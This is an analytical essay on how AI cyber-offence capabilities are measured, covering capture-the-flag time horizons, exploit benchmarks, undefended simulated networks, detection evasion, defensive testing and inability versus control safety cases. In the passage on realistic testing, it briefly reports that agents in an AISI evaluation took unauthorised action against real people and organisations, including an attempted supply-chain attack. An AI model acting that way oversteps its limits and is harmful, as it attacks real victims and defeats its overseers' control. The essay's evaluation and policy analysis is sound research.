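No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Scores on ExploitBench rose even faster. In July 2026, the best models in the British and American assessment wrote full exploits for about half of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark, and on 1 September OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra.

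AISI tracks this progress by estimating a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The change raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May AISI couldn't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. For software tasks in general, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data.

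These estimates are less exact than they sound, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit. When a model solves every task, testers learn that it can solve the hardest one, but not how much harder a task it could solve.

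The limit on tokens also affects the horizon. According to AISI, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite in May was only 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure must be partly an extrapolation, unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI keeps the low limit for its long-term trend because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The low limit is reasonable for tracking progress, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

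A threshold can also be untestable because it is far above the hardest available test. A regulator that wants to know whether a model can break into "many" well-protected systems needs a test that today's best models mostly fail, and has to replace it when they stop failing. FrontierCyber can still measure improvement, since Astra left 140 of its 226 challenges unsolved, but Astra solved two and a half times as many as Sol had.

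Models can also rank differently on different tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, which sceptics took as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. An outside analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but found its lead in discovering flaws less clear. A threshold that averages the two skills would hide this difference, which matters because a maintainer mostly needs a model that finds flaws, while an attacker with a list of public flaws mostly needs one that exploits them.

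### Networks without defenders

The simulated networks have no security staff monitoring them and no software that detects attacks. A model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers made sure that a route to the end exists, but a real network may not have one. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. Many real businesses have networks like that, though a large bank probably doesn't.

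Detection could greatly reduce a model's success rate. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then stopped the attack, the chance of completing them all unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on the undefended network would then succeed about 12% of the time. The 5% is invented, and many real alerts go unread for days. Still, a model that leaves few traces could be far more dangerous than one that is easier to detect but has the same score on The Last Ones.

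Irregular has tested evasion separately. In its smaller, self-contained challenges, Astra succeeded at 52% of evasion tasks and Sol at 51%, while success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. Irregular also found that Astra did not succeed in attacking fully hardened targets. OpenAI had its own evidence for rating Astra Critical, including an attack on an operating system that it considers well protected. Both findings may be right if the companies mean different things by "hardened", so a threshold would have to define that term too.

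AISI is building networks with monitoring, detection software and defenders who respond during the attack. Tests on these networks should produce better estimates, but more realistic tests are also riskier and have to be isolated more carefully from the real internet. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident.

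### Measuring the defence

Far fewer tests measure how well a model defends. The best known is probably BountyBench, in which a model has to detect a real flaw, exploit it and patch it, so researchers can compare its attacking and defending skills on the same software. The best result that Anterola and colleagues cite is 5 of 47 tasks on the first attempt. They don't separate detection, exploitation and patching, so we can't tell from this figure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the model. The figure also may not reflect the strongest models of late 2026.

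*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines several kinds of test, including ten simulated environments meant to cover attacks, network defence and the response to attacks. However, four of the first five environments listed mainly require the model to break in, for example by guessing passwords or exploiting a website. The other involves investigating an intrusion that has already happened. A high overall score would therefore be weak evidence of defensive skill.

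AISI came closer to measuring defence in practice when its staff spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise included repair, which most benchmarks leave out. But AISI has skilled engineers who had time for this work, so the result is weak evidence of what a town council with one IT technician could do.

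A more useful test would put the same model on both sides of a simulated network. Researchers would first measure how often it completes the attack when nobody defends, then repeat the test with a second copy that watches for intruders and repairs flaws. If completions fell from 60% to 15%, the defence would have prevented three quarters of them. Nobody has measured the share of harm that defenders prevent, and this would give a first estimate for one network. Researchers could also give the attacker a newer model than the defender to measure how much a few months' lead helps the attacker.

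No simulation can show how fast real owners install patches, because the delays come from approval procedures, staff shortages and forgotten machines. One way to measure this is to count server-days of exposure. For each serious flaw, researchers would add up the days each server remains vulnerable after a working exploit exists, until its owner patches or disconnects it. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 servers stay exposed for 42 days and the rest are patched before the exploit is ready. The total is 210,000 server-days. If the owners of half those 5,000 servers switched to automatic updates, the total would fall to 105,000, but the median patching time for all 100,000 servers would not change. A threshold based on the median would therefore not reflect this improvement or a similar deterioration.

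Researchers can already collect some of these data by scanning the internet for servers that reveal which software version they run. They can't see machines inside company networks this way, so a regulator would need reports from software makers or the machines' owners. It would also have to check a sample of these reports, because owners who neglect their machines are unlikely to keep good records.

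Thresholds that compare a model with its rivals require measuring the gap between open and closed models, which also varies with the test. In July, AISI found that on the capture-the-flag tasks the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on the simulated networks it matched only one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Opponents of a release could cite the longer gap and its supporters the shorter one, so the rule would have to specify the test in advance.

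### Whether a developer can still argue inability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could use such tests to argue that a model is safe to release. It uses the inability argument, which has to hold even with all the model's safeguards removed.

To make this argument, the developer starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until a test can support each one. The developer first identifies the easiest ways someone could do serious harm. One example is a person with some technical skill but no security training who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a junior security professional. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones either.

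Next, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and explains why they are good substitutes. Finally, the developer tests the model and shows that it scores no better than the junior professional would. The template also requires the developer to list what could defeat the argument, such as unrealistic tasks or a token limit that is too low. Since nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, the developer must also watch for new ones and be ready to revise the case.

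Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk in their template because they thought nobody could reliably connect test scores to one. They also left out the model's benefits, assuming that someone else had already considered them when deciding how much risk is acceptable. So a developer can't use the template by itself to argue that defenders would gain more from a model than attackers would.

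In 2024 the inability argument was plausible for most models. GPT-4o, released that year, averaged fewer than two steps on The Last Ones, although AISI gave it only 10 million tokens. The argument no longer holds for the strongest models of 2026. AISI found that models went from completing junior-level tasks in 2023 to completing the first expert-level ones in 2025, and Mythos Preview now solves most of the expert-level tasks. A beginner doesn't need to understand an attack that a model can carry out by itself, so a model's score when it works alone is relevant to how much it could help a beginner, even though it doesn't measure that help directly.

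A developer can still make the argument for a weaker model that fails junior-level tasks even with many runs and a generous token limit. For a stronger model, the developer could make a narrower claim instead, such as that the model can't break into fully hardened systems. Irregular's results support that claim for Astra. But the claim doesn't cover weakly defended networks, which are the easiest targets and the first to consider under the template. The claim might also be false for the next model, given how quickly Astra improved on Sol.

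The usual alternative is to argue from control, which means accepting that the model is capable of serious harm and claiming that safeguards prevent it. OpenAI reasoned this way when it released Astra with its more dangerous functions held back. Evidence for such an argument has to come from attempts to get past the safeguards and the vetting, because a score on The Last Ones doesn't measure how well either works.

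Developers of open-weight models can't rely on control, because after release they can't keep the safeguards in place or withdraw the model. Kimi K3's single complete run refutes a claim of total inability, at least for weakly defended networks. The developer of a similar open model could still argue that attackers already have equally good tools, which researchers can check by running the same tests on other models. It could also argue that defences are now strong enough to withstand the model, but that would require measurements of protection that don't yet exist.
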